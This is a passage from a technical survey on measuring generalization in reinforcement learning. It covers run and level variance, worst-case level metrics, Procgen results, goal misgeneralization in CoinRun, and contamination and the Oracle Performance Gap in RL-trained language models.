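$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar R) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{level}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{nm}.$$

The three variances describe differences between runs, differences in difficulty between levels, and everything else, such as chance during play or a run that happens to suit a particular level. Adding runs does not reduce the between-level term. If success rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs and 0.30 between levels, then five runs on 100 shared levels give a standard error of about 0.054, ignoring the small last term. Testing the same five runs on 1,000 levels lowers it to 0.046. Using ten runs on the original 100 levels lowers it to 0.044, but requires training five more agents.

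When all runs are tested on the same sample of levels, a confidence interval calculated only from the spread between runs leaves out the error from sampling those levels. Every agent may score well because the sampled levels were easy. This error matters most when comparing a test return with a fixed requirement or with the training return. Two algorithms tested on the same levels share much of the error, so it partly cancels in the difference between their scores.

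### Rare failures and bootstrap intervals

The mean return over runs may not describe any agent the algorithm is likely to produce. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill. The average return was about −425, but most agents ended near −450 and a smaller group near −250.

To show how much agents vary, Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, which is meant to contain a chosen share, such as 90 percent, of all agents the algorithm could produce. With more runs, its width approaches the true spread, while a confidence interval for the mean keeps narrowing towards a single value. A confidence interval can therefore be very narrow even when agents differ greatly.

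Rare failures are easy to miss with few runs. In another task, PuddleWorld, about 5 percent of DQN runs ended with very low returns. The probability that ten runs include no such failure is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. A researcher with ten good runs would overestimate the mean and underestimate its uncertainty. In this task, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and about 30 for an accurate estimate of the mean.

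A bootstrap interval uses resampling instead of assuming a normal distribution. For averages over games, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified version, which resamples within each game. With eight games and six runs per game, a program draws six runs at random from each game's six, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean of the 48 scores. It repeats this many times, often 10,000, and reports the range of the middle 95 percent of the results. Because the games stay fixed, the interval shows how much the average might change with new training runs on these eight games, not how the algorithm would do on other games.

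Bootstrap resamples cannot include a kind of failure that none of the original runs had. Resampling three runs of a game can produce only ten different combinations. Keshari warns that bootstrap intervals can understate the uncertainty even with six runs.

The interquartile mean makes rare failures less visible by design. Patterson and colleagues found occasional catastrophic DQN runs in nearly every environment they tried. Some agents never left a corner, and others learned to jump off a cliff immediately. An interquartile mean over the runs in a single environment drops such agents with the rest of the bottom quarter. The average becomes more stable because it excludes evidence of a real weakness in the algorithm. Patterson and colleagues consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of environments, where a few trivial or nearly impossible games would otherwise distort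 the comparison, and they report that its designers intended it for this use.

### Success on the worst levels

A single agent's average can also obscure its failures on particular levels. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time on every level has the same average success rate as one that always solves 70 percent of levels and never solves the rest. On the worst tenth of levels, however, the first agent's success rate is still 70 percent, while the second's is zero.

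Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, proposed measuring this directly. They studied methods that choose training levels to suit an agent's current ability, which researchers had usually tested on a few hand-designed levels. They argue that such levels are arbitrary and leave untested the main claim for these methods, that the agents cope with the hardest solvable levels. Their measure is the conditional value at risk, a term from finance for the average outcome in the worst cases. If $p(c)$ is the agent's success rate on level $c$, and $q_\alpha$ is the success rate that separates the worst $\alpha$ percent of levels from the rest, then

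$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[p(c) \mid p(c) \le q_\alpha\big].$$

To estimate it, they sample 10,000 solvable levels, run the agent for 10 episodes on each, and select the worst $\alpha$ percent. They then rerun the agent on those levels and report the average success rate from the new episodes. They repeat the procedure for every training run, so each agent faces its own worst levels.

The new episodes are necessary because some levels land in the worst group through bad luck. If an agent's true success rate is 0.7 on every level, the worst tenth will average about 0.44 in the first 10 episodes, but new episodes on those levels will average about 0.7. When levels differ in difficulty, the new estimate will still be slightly optimistic, because the noisy selection misses some of the truly worst levels.

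Removing unsolvable levels matters more for an average over the worst levels than for one over all levels. If 1 percent of levels have no solution, the mean success rate over all levels can still reach 0.99, but the mean over the worst tenth cannot exceed 0.9. The worst hundredth would contain only unsolvable levels, so its mean would be 0.

A ranking by worst levels can differ from a ranking by average success. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) repeated the procedure with 10 runs per method. In two environments, the results roughly matched the ordinary evaluation. In the ordinary evaluation on Minigrid, the paper's own method solved considerably more held-out levels than earlier methods only when it selected training levels by learnability, the product $p(1-p)$ of an agent's success and failure rates on a level. On the worst Minigrid levels, a version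 that selected by regret did much better than every other method. The two tests probably used different sets of levels, which may explain part of this reversal.

Reporting worst-level scores takes many more episodes than reporting an average. Ten episodes on each of 10,000 levels is 100,000 per agent, not counting the repeat. Keshari's 384 episodes on 100 held-out levels are fewer than four per level, enough for a mean but not for reliable scores on individual levels. A fast simulator makes the larger number practical, but tests on physical robots would usually have to use fewer levels.

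### Objections to absolute returns

A high test return on one benchmark may indicate little about performance on any other task. Kirk and colleagues raise this concern but still prioritize test performance. The train-test gap has the same limitation because it is computed from the same levels. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any single measure can track progress on such a broad class of problems, because the goals of different problems may even conflict. They recommend problem-specific benchmarks, which would let someone with a particular use in mind look at results for the difficulties the agent will face.

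Test return does not show why an agent failed, which is a good reason to publish the training return as well. This takes almost no extra work, and readers can then calculate the gap themselves. They could not recover either return from the gap alone.

The most serious objection to comparing absolute returns is that test return often rises with longer training, more levels or a larger network, so researchers may present the effect of a larger computing budget as a better algorithm. In the Procgen experiments, larger networks generalized significantly better from 500 training levels. Doubling the channels in every layer roughly quadruples the parameters, so a comparison that ignores network size can credit the algorithm with a gain that came from the extra parameters.

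Researchers can largely answer this objection by fixing the training budget. In the NeurIPS 2020 competition, where every entry had the same limits on steps, levels and time, one team raised the normalized test score from the baseline's 0.20 to 0.53 without changing the basic PPO algorithm. But the limits did not cover the searches for good settings that teams ran beforehand. Mohanty and colleagues count 4,805 submissions and more than 172,000 trained checkpoints over the whole competition. A fair comparison therefore has to report the budget for tuning as well as for the final runs.

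Longer training or a larger network does not guarantee a higher test return. Keshari's longer heist runs improved on the training levels without a measurable gain on new ones. Trumpp and colleagues achieved a 17 percent higher interquartile mean on test levels with a network that had 35 percent fewer parameters than the standard one. Still, a gain from more training is useful to someone who just needs an agent that works and has the compute to train it.

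### A model results table

A results table can report both returns and the gap with little extra space. The example below uses Keshari's 8-million-step runs with sampled actions. Each game has six runs, three for each network design. Random floors for the same levels are in parentheses beside the returns, and 95 percent bootstrap intervals are in square brackets.

| Game | Training return (floor) | Test return (floor) | Test return minus floor | Train-test gap | Normalized test return |
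|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 18.12 (1.40) | 18.35 (1.67) | 16.68 [14.78, 18.72] | −0.23 [−0.79, 0.48] | 0.26 |
| Fruitbot | 24.10 (−2.43) | 22.89 (−2.66) | 25.55 [24.72, 26.34] | 1.22 [0.51, 1.92] | 0.72 |
| Bigfish | 4.40 (0.90) | 2.82 (0.84) | 1.98 [0.72, 3.37] | 1.58 [0.92, 2.42] | 0.05 |
| CoinRun | 5.74 (2.94) | 5.72 (3.28) | 2.44 [1.73, 3.17] | 0.02 [−0.22, 0.23] | 0.14 |
| Miner | 7.48 (1.24) | 5.93 (1.17) | 4.76 [4.19, 5.33] | 1.55 [1.05, 1.97] | 0.39 |
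| Dodgeball | 1.69 (0.57) | 1.09 (0.47) | 0.62 [0.40, 0.92] | 0.59 [0.37, 0.78] | −0.02 |
| Bossfight | 1.70 (0.01) | 1.36 (0.09) | 1.27 [0.44, 2.17] | 0.34 [0.04, 0.70] | 0.07 |
| Heist | 4.42 (3.54) | 2.88 (3.15) | −0.27 [−0.86, 0.31] | 1.54 [1.26, 1.82] | −0.10 |

In bigfish and bossfight, the interval for the return above the floor excludes zero, although Keshari found no significant difference in a corrected test. Listing the two network designs separately in a table would show how much their results differed in these games.

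## Finding out why the test return is low

Researchers can't determine why an agent failed from its test return and train-test gap. An agent that memorized its training levels and one that learned to pursue the wrong object can complete the same share of new levels. Telling such causes apart takes further experiments, and it makes sense to start with those that require the least effort.

### Four checks in order

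| Check | Result that points to a cause | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the training return | It is low | The agent has not learned the task |
| Retrain with more levels | Training return starts high and falls, while test return rises | Memorization |
| Train an oracle agent on the full distribution | It also scores low | The levels are too hard, or the agent lacks information |
| Change one factor at a time | Return is good until a particular factor changes | Reliance on that factor |

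Leaper, a Procgen game about crossing traffic and floating logs, shows why it helps to check training return first. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* lists average returns for PPO of 5.5 on 200 training levels and 4.9 on test levels. PPG, a related algorithm that trains the policy and its return estimates in separate phases, averaged 9.3 and 8.5. PPG's returns show that the levels were learnable, so PPO's main problem was learning the game, and a method for reducing overfitting would have helped little.

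Adding training levels gives clear evidence of memorization only if test return rises. A fall in training return may just mean that the network is too small, or the training too short, for more varied levels. For Cobbe and colleagues' small CoinRun network, test return rose and training return fell as the training set grew from 100 to 8,000 levels.

If the oracle fails too, the researcher can give it information it normally lacks, such as a view of the whole maze instead of a small patch. A large improvement would show that missing information was the obstacle. If nothing changes, the levels may be unsolvable, or too hard for the algorithm within its training budget.

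Changing one factor requires an environment with adjustable settings, and the changed levels must stay solvable. A low test return can also have more than one cause. In heist, PPO averaged 6.1 out of a possible 10 on training levels and 2.4 on test levels, so it had both a learning problem and a large gap.

### Uncertainty about the environment

An agent can master its training levels and still have learned the wrong kind of policy for new ones. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map that marks the enclosure, or it can look through the windows of every habitat, which finds the otters 95 percent of the time. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so using the map is the better strategy during training. But if it would misread more than 5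 percent of new maps, it should look through the windows when it visits a new zoo.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot does not learn to read every map from a few training zoos. Its experience therefore fits several environments. Ghosh and colleagues represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over environments, given the training data. Each test episode works as if someone had drawn an environment from that distribution without telling the agent which one. If the distribution is correct, the policy with the highest average return over these draws also has the highest expected test return.

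They tested the idea with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its type. A correct guess earns 0 and a wrong one earns −1. The episode ends after a correct guess or 20 guesses. Suppose there are three types and, given the training data, a new picture has probability 0.6 of being a shirt, 0.3 of being a coat and 0.1 of being a dress.

| Strategy | Expected return |
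|---|---|
| Always guess shirt | −8.0 |
| Guess at random with fixed probabilities of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 | −1.7 |
| Guess shirt first, then any type at random | −1.2 |
| Guess shirt, then coat, then dress | −0.5 |

Always guessing shirt loses no points in 60 percent of cases and 20 points in the other 40 percent, for an average loss of $0.4 \times 20 = 8$. Working through the types in order loses one point if the answer is coat and two if it is dress, for an average loss of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. On a training picture, the agent knows the answer and guesses correctly at once, so an agent that would repeat its mistakes earns the same return as one that would correct them. Training therefore doesn't reward the agent for learning to correct its mistakes.

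The fixed probabilities in the table are the best available to an agent without memory. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of guessing type $y$, the agent makes $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses on average when $y$ is correct, ignoring the time limit. Minimizing the average over all types gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \sqrt{p(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is correct. The best policy without memory is therefore random, even though each picture has only one right answer. This fits the Procgen games in which sampled actions beat greedy ones.

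Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN to classify 10,000 clothing pictures, with repeated guesses at each picture. It learned to repeat its first answer even when it was wrong. Agents that guessed randomly after a first mistake, or that eliminated wrong answers, did equally well in training and better on test pictures.

Under uncertainty, the best action can also be one that is not the best in any of the possible environments. Suppose two environments are equally likely. Action A earns 1 per step in the first and −2 in the second, action B earns the reverse, and waiting earns 0. Without memory, the agent should always wait, because A and B each lose 0.5 per step on average. An agent that remembers its rewards can try A once, losing 0.5 on average, and then earn 1 on every later step by repeating A or switching to B. Trying A to gather information is therefore better than waiting in any episode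 longer than one step.

To apply the argument to Procgen, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the 200 training levels and penalized disagreement among them. The combined policy, called LEEP, keeps any action that is likely under at least one of the four. It beat PPO on test levels in maze, heist and dodgeball, and matched it in bigfish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP's did not.

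The evidence for LEEP as a general remedy is weaker. In the later comparison in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, it scored 3.2 in starpilot, against 24.9 for PPO, and 1.1 in miner, against 7.8. Its training returns in these games were also poor, at 5.3 and 1.9. These results show that accounting for uncertainty in this way can make the game itself harder to learn. They do not refute the argument about uncertainty, because LEEP only roughly approximates the best policy.

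### Exploration during training

An agent may do badly on new levels because it never visited the relevant situations in training. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrated this on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent always started training episodes in one corner and tried to reach a goal in another. In the test, it started from a third corner. Each step gave a reward of −0.04, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 2.

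They compared two ways of exploring, each over 100 trials of 1,000 episodes. One agent usually took the action it thought best and occasionally a random one. The other added a bonus for actions it had rarely tried and chose the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return of action $a$ in state $s$, $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried that action there, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. Only the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route from the test corner. Each agent stored a separate value for every square and action, so overfitting by a neural network cannot explain the difference.

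For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues used several estimates of the return and directed the agent towards actions for which the estimates differed. They separated these differences, which more experience can reduce, from the spread in returns that remains because the agent cannot tell which level it is playing. Over five runs per game, their method's median normalized test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on, and its interquartile mean was more than twice QR-DQN's. Its mean was only about the same as that of IDAAC, then the leading method on Procgen. Better exploration can also help an agent learn its training levels, so we cannot tell from these test scores alone how much of the gain came from better transfer.

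A later method, *Explore-Go* (2024), has the agent explore at the start of every training episode so that it then practises from a wider range of states. The paper presents this as a step that can be added to most existing algorithms.

### Exploration on the test level

Exploring during the test can help even when the agent cannot recognize the level. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* illustrates this with mazes whose walls and goal are invisible. An agent with memory succeeded in 85 percent of the 128 mazes it trained on, presumably by bumping into walls until it recognized the maze. On new mazes it did about as well as a random policy, so hiding what differs between levels had not stopped it from memorizing the training levels.

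The researchers then trained agents to explore by rewarding them at each step based on how much the current image differed from earlier images in the same episode. With 200 training mazes, the train-test gap for this exploration reward was 1.7 percent, against 38.8 percent for agents trained to reach the goal. In jumper, another Procgen game, the gaps were 8.5 and 27.5 percent. The researchers suggest that exploration is harder to memorize because it does not lead to one specific sequence of actions.

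The ExpGen method combines a network that explores with ten networks trained on the game's reward. The agent takes an action if enough of the ten agree on it. Otherwise, it explores for a random number of steps and then checks their choices again. The table gives mean test returns after 25 million training steps on 200 levels. IDAAC discourages the network from relying on irrelevant details, and PLR (prioritized level replay) changes how often the agent trains on each level.

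| Game | PPO | PLR | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Bigfish | 2.9 | 10.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 8.7 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Solving a maze or heist level earns 10 points, so ExpGen's average test returns of 8.3 in maze and 7.4 in heist mean that it solved 83 percent and 74 percent of new levels. It improved on PPO for different reasons in the two games. In maze, PPO averaged 9.1 on training levels and ExpGen 9.6, so 2.2 of the 2.7 points gained on test levels came from a smaller train-test gap. In heist, training return rose from 6.1 to 9.4, which accounts for 3.3 of the 5.0 points gained on test levels.

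ExpGen scored below PPO in plunder and far below IDAAC in bigfish, where visual details such as the colours of the fish vary between levels. A combination of ExpGen and IDAAC matched IDAAC in both games and still reached 7.8 in maze. No method did well in dodgeball. ExpGen trains eleven networks and PPO trains one, so the table compares methods that used different amounts of computation.

Exploring at test time is sensible only if the agent can recover from its mistakes, for example by walking back from a dead end in a maze. A robot that collides with something cannot undo the collision. One proposed safeguard is to also estimate how good each action is, so that the agent can avoid exploratory actions that look dangerous.

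### Which training levels the agent replays

Two agents can train on the same 200 levels and generalize differently because they played each level a different number of times. PLR records how far the agent's predicted returns on each level were from the actual returns, and replays levels with large errors more often. In the table, PLR beat PPO by 8 points in bigfish and 1.8 in miner, but made no difference in maze.

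*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* proposes an explanation. Two levels can look identical at first but lead to different returns, so a network can predict both returns exactly only if it learns to recognize each level. Very small prediction errors therefore suggest memorization, and PLR plays levels with such errors less often.

The study measures memorization by mutual information, which is high when the network's internal state reveals which level the agent is playing. Earlier theory gives an upper bound on the train-test gap:

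$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,\text{MI}(L,\pi)}.$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $\text{MI}(L,\pi)$ is the mutual information between the levels and the policy, and $D$ is twice the largest possible absolute value of the expected return. If the mutual information stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound.

The researchers compared ways of sampling levels on all 16 Procgen games. Compared with uniform sampling, choosing levels by prediction error raised training return slightly and test return much more. Choosing levels to directly minimize mutual information produced the smallest gap, but it harmed training so much that the harm outweighed the benefit. This is consistent with the bound, which limits the gap but not the test return.

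An agent can also train on newly generated levels instead of replaying a fixed set. This reduced mutual information further, but existing methods tended to generate levels unlike the ones the agent would face at test time, which lowered test return. For example, if a trail of green tiles leads to the goal in the target mazes but the generator scatters green tiles at random, the agent learns to ignore a useful cue. The study's generator imitates the original training levels. Agents trained with it earned 1.25 times the return of the next best method on held-out levels, and two to three times as much on harder versions of the task.

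Later comparisons have not found a single best rule for choosing levels. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, the best rule for Minigrid depended on whether the test used ordinary levels or the levels where each agent did worst.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent may keep all its skills on a changed level but use them to go to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or acts aimlessly.

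The main experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" used Procgen's CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, it was at a random accessible point. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

*CoinRun* (2023) gives rates for a similar experiment. An agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. This is only slightly more than the 55.50 percent for a baseline agent, which often collected the coin because it lay on the way to the right. The study attributes the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and reports that the agent ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible,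 rather than using a random policy, which would be the wrong reference for this test.

An ordinary held-out test cannot reveal the problem. As Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of every level the generator can produce. Let $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ be a policy that seeks the coin and $\pi_{\text{right}}$ an equally skilled policy that runs to the right. Then

$$R(\pi_{\text{coin}}, \mathcal{M}_c) = R(\pi_{\text{right}}, \mathcal{M}_c) \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

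Because the returns are equal on each level, the average returns over any training or test set are equal too, and so are the train-test gaps. Cobbe and colleagues' best agents reached the coin on about 98 percent of new levels, which is consistent with either goal. Testing on more levels from the same generator would not tell the goals apart, so the experimenter needs levels that the generator would never produce.

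Even then, several explanations may fit the agent's behavior on the new levels. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of a level might be seeking the wall there. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, it passed through and kept going right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future return gave its highest values just before the wall. The policy and the part that estimates return had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

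Other experiments separated goals that had coincided in training. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Another agent was trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. In test levels with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

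More varied training can correct the goal an agent learns. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The amount of variation required depends on the game. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, agents kept relying on that location until the cheese was spread over quite a large region during training.

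*CoinRun* also reports an agent that generalized to the correct goal after learning from the altered levels without receiving their rewards. This result is not zero-shot under Kirk and colleagues' definition because the agent used data from the test environment.

### Learned certificates of correct generalization

To test whether an agent relies on the coin's position, someone has to think of moving the coin. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes a way to flag the steps at which an agent's behaviour goes wrong without having to choose a suspect factor in advance. The method applies to sequences of similar tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states, and the start, the goal or both shift by a regular amount from one task to the next.

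Their certificate is a function $\mathcal{C}(s,i)$ that assigns a number to state $s$ in task $i$. It has to meet four conditions:

- The number is zero or higher at safe states along the demonstrations.
- It falls by more than a fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches the goal.
- Its value at the goal of one task is higher than its value at the start of the next.
- It is negative at every unsafe state.

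If the number starts at 10 and falls by more than 0.5 at each step without becoming negative, the agent must reach the goal within 20 steps. The researchers prove that every demonstration meeting the conditions completes its task safely. The proof covers only the demonstrations, so it does not guarantee that a new agent will succeed on a new task.

They used a planning program to generate demonstration routes, some successful and some that hit an unsafe state. They then trained a recurrent network to approximate the certificate, with a penalty for each violated condition. To evaluate an agent, they ran it on unseen tasks and calculated the percentage of states at which it violated the conditions.

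The experiments testing this used a simulated car, a two-jointed arm and a more complex robotic arm. The car experiments had 5 training tasks and 15 unseen ones, and the arm experiments had 4 training tasks and 6 unseen ones. Across a range of algorithms and ten repetitions, agents with fewer violations generally solved more unseen tasks. Obstacles made the tasks much harder, and some runs had violations at more than 90 percent of states.

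This agreement follows partly from how the measure is defined, because every step after a collision counts as a violation, and a collision also means that the agent failed the task. The evaluation still runs the agent on unseen tasks, where counting successes is simpler. Unlike a success count, the certificate could locate the step where progress stopped, but the main results compare overall violation rates and do not test whether fixing the flagged behaviour improves an agent.

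Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs high-quality demonstrations that represent the wider family of tasks, which may be hard to obtain in a poorly understood environment. The framework also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that unsafe states are irreversible. Unrepresentative demonstrations could recreate the CoinRun problem. If every demonstration ended with a coin at the far right, the learned certificate could measure progress to the right and pass an agent that ran past a moved coin.

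## Testing language models trained with reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict text from an enormous collection, then often train it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a person or a program judges to be good. Test return and the train-test gap also apply to these models. A prompt, such as a mathematics problem, takes the place of a level, and the tokens of the answer are the actions. If a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean return is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Some tasks take many steps. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs programs, and a web agent clicks through the pages of an online shop to buy a product.

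For language model agents trained with reinforcement learning, "unseen" can mean a new task or a new environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) defines both. The experimenter divides each environment's tasks into training and validation sets that do not overlap. Testing on the validation tasks measures generalization within the environment, such as whether an agent trained to buy lamps on a website can also buy shoes there. Cross-domain generalization means doing well in environments that the agent never trained in, where the states, actions and dynamics may all differ.

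Testing a language model is only partly like testing a game-playing agent. A Procgen agent starts with random weights, but a language model may solve most of the test problems before reinforcement learning begins, so the main baseline is the starting model's score rather than a random policy's. Experimenters know which tasks the reinforcement learning used but rarely know everything in the pretraining text, so a task held out from reinforcement learning may not be new to the model. Language models also serve many purposes, and training that helps with mathematics can harm performance elsewhere, which a mathematics test won't detect. The score also depends on the harness, the code that feeds the model observations, manages its memory and scores it.

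### Seen and faulty test items

Contamination means that a model's training data included test items or close copies of them. Suppose a coding model passes 80 percent of its training tasks and would pass 60 percent of new ones. If a fifth of the test tasks were in its training data and it solves all of those from memory, its test score is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.68$. Contamination raises the test score from 0.60 to 0.68 and shrinks the train-test gap from 0.20 to 0.12, although the model is no better at new tasks.

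Faulty tasks also distort both measures. If a tenth of the test tasks reject every correct solution, the same model scores 0.54 without contamination, and the gap grows to 0.26. If the training tasks are faulty at the same rate, the gap shrinks instead, as it does with unsolvable game levels. Correcting the gap requires knowing how many faulty tasks each set contains.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software, found that models had been trained on some of the tasks and that some of the automatic tests rejected correct repairs. If a test accepts only the original programmer's repair, a model that has memorized that repair will pass, while a more capable model that writes a different correct repair will fail.

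Keeping test items secret does not fully solve the problem. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, describes how a developer could get around the secrecy of its earlier grid puzzles. A model generates puzzles similar to the public ones, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, the private ones are no longer very different from the training data. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on puzzles in this format. The public puzzles use the same numbering, however, so it does not show that the model had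 seen any private ones.

### The Oracle Performance Gap

*Rethinking RL Evaluation*, which first appeared in October 2025 and was later revised for the Findings of the ACL 2026 conference, asks whether an ordinary train-test split can still reveal differences between reinforcement learning methods. Its measure, the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG), compares a model trained on a benchmark's training split with an oracle trained directly on the test split:

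$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P(M_{\text{test}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}) - P(M_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}})}{P(M_{\text{test}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}})}.$$

$P(M, \mathcal{D})$ is the pass rate of model $M$ on problems $\mathcal{D}$, and the subscript of $M$ shows which split it was trained on. An OPG of 10 percent means that the ordinary model's pass rate is 90 percent of the oracle's. Both models are tested on the same problems, so unlike the train-test gap, the OPG cannot come from one split being harder than the other.

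The main experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The MATH dataset contains competition problems, GSM8K contains school word problems, and DeepScaler contains about 40,000 mathematics problems from several sources. HeadQA contains multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams. The researchers compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers.

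| Benchmark and model | Start | RL: training split | RL: test split | RL: OPG | SFT: training split | SFT: test split | SFT: OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00 | 31.02 | 40.00 | 22.45 |
| MATH, 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 | 42.00 | 64.20 | 34.58 |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 | 64.82 | 68.05 | 4.75 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 | 75.36 | 79.04 | 4.66 |
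| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77 | 22.57 | 27.03 | 16.50 |
| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 | 23.51 | 36.76 | 36.04 |
| HeadQA, 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49 | 41.22 | 54.96 | 25.00 |
| HeadQA, 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 | 35.52 | 52.24 | 32.01 |

All figures are percentages. The SFT models in the training-split column learned from solutions that included reasoning steps. SFT on questions and answers alone did much worse. For example, the 7B model scored 23.60 on MATH.

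With reinforcement learning, the OPG was never much above 1 percent. It also stayed below 2 percent in tests with another algorithm, another model family, and questions about medicine and logic. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* concludes that these benchmarks are too uniform. If training on the test problems gives no advantage, then solving "unseen" problems is weak evidence of generalization.

A more favourable reading of the same numbers is that reinforcement learning taught the models something that works on new problems of the same kind. A method that generalizes well should produce a near-zero gap, as the larger CoinRun network did with 16,000 training levels. The best support for this reading comes from HeadQA, where training on the training split raised the 7B model's score by 22.96 points, against 23.36 for training on the test split, so almost the whole gain carried over. Some of that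 gain may have little to do with medicine, though. The 7B model started below the 3B model, which suggests that it was losing points for another reason, such as the format of its answers.

The oracle's advantage may also be small because it memorized very little. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* treats the oracle as an upper bound on what memorization can achieve, but the 7B oracle still failed 26 percent of the MATH problems it had trained on. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and the researchers sampled five answers per problem in each of five passes through the data. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, it has about a 22 percent chance of producing even one correct answer in 25 attempts. Without a correct answer, every attempt earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. An oracle that memorized little will have a small advantage on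 any benchmark, however varied.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is also less informative than it looks, because SFT mostly damaged the models. SFT on the training split left every model below its starting score, and even the SFT oracles scored below the starting model in five of eight cases. On HeadQA, the SFT oracles' scores match the starting scores to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. The large OPGs for SFT are therefore weak evidence about how supervised training would generalize if done well.

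The claim that the OPG stayed low with less training data also needs qualification. With a tenth of the training split, the 3B model scored 82.95 on GSM8K and 62.98 on HeadQA. Against the same oracles, its OPG was about 5.7 percent on GSM8K, higher than SFT's 4.75 percent, and about 6.8 percent on HeadQA.

Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. The simpler is to test the oracle on new problems from the same source. If it does as well on them as on the problems it trained on, it has memorized almost nothing, and we can infer little about the benchmark from a small OPG. The second is to calculate the OPG for a more distant split, for example by training one model on algebra and an oracle on geometry, then testing both on geometry. A large OPG there would suggest that the usual splits give a small one because their training and test problems are similar. If the OPG stayed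 near zero even though the oracle had clearly learned its problems, the small gap could be attributed to reinforcement learning.

### Harder, more distant and altered problems

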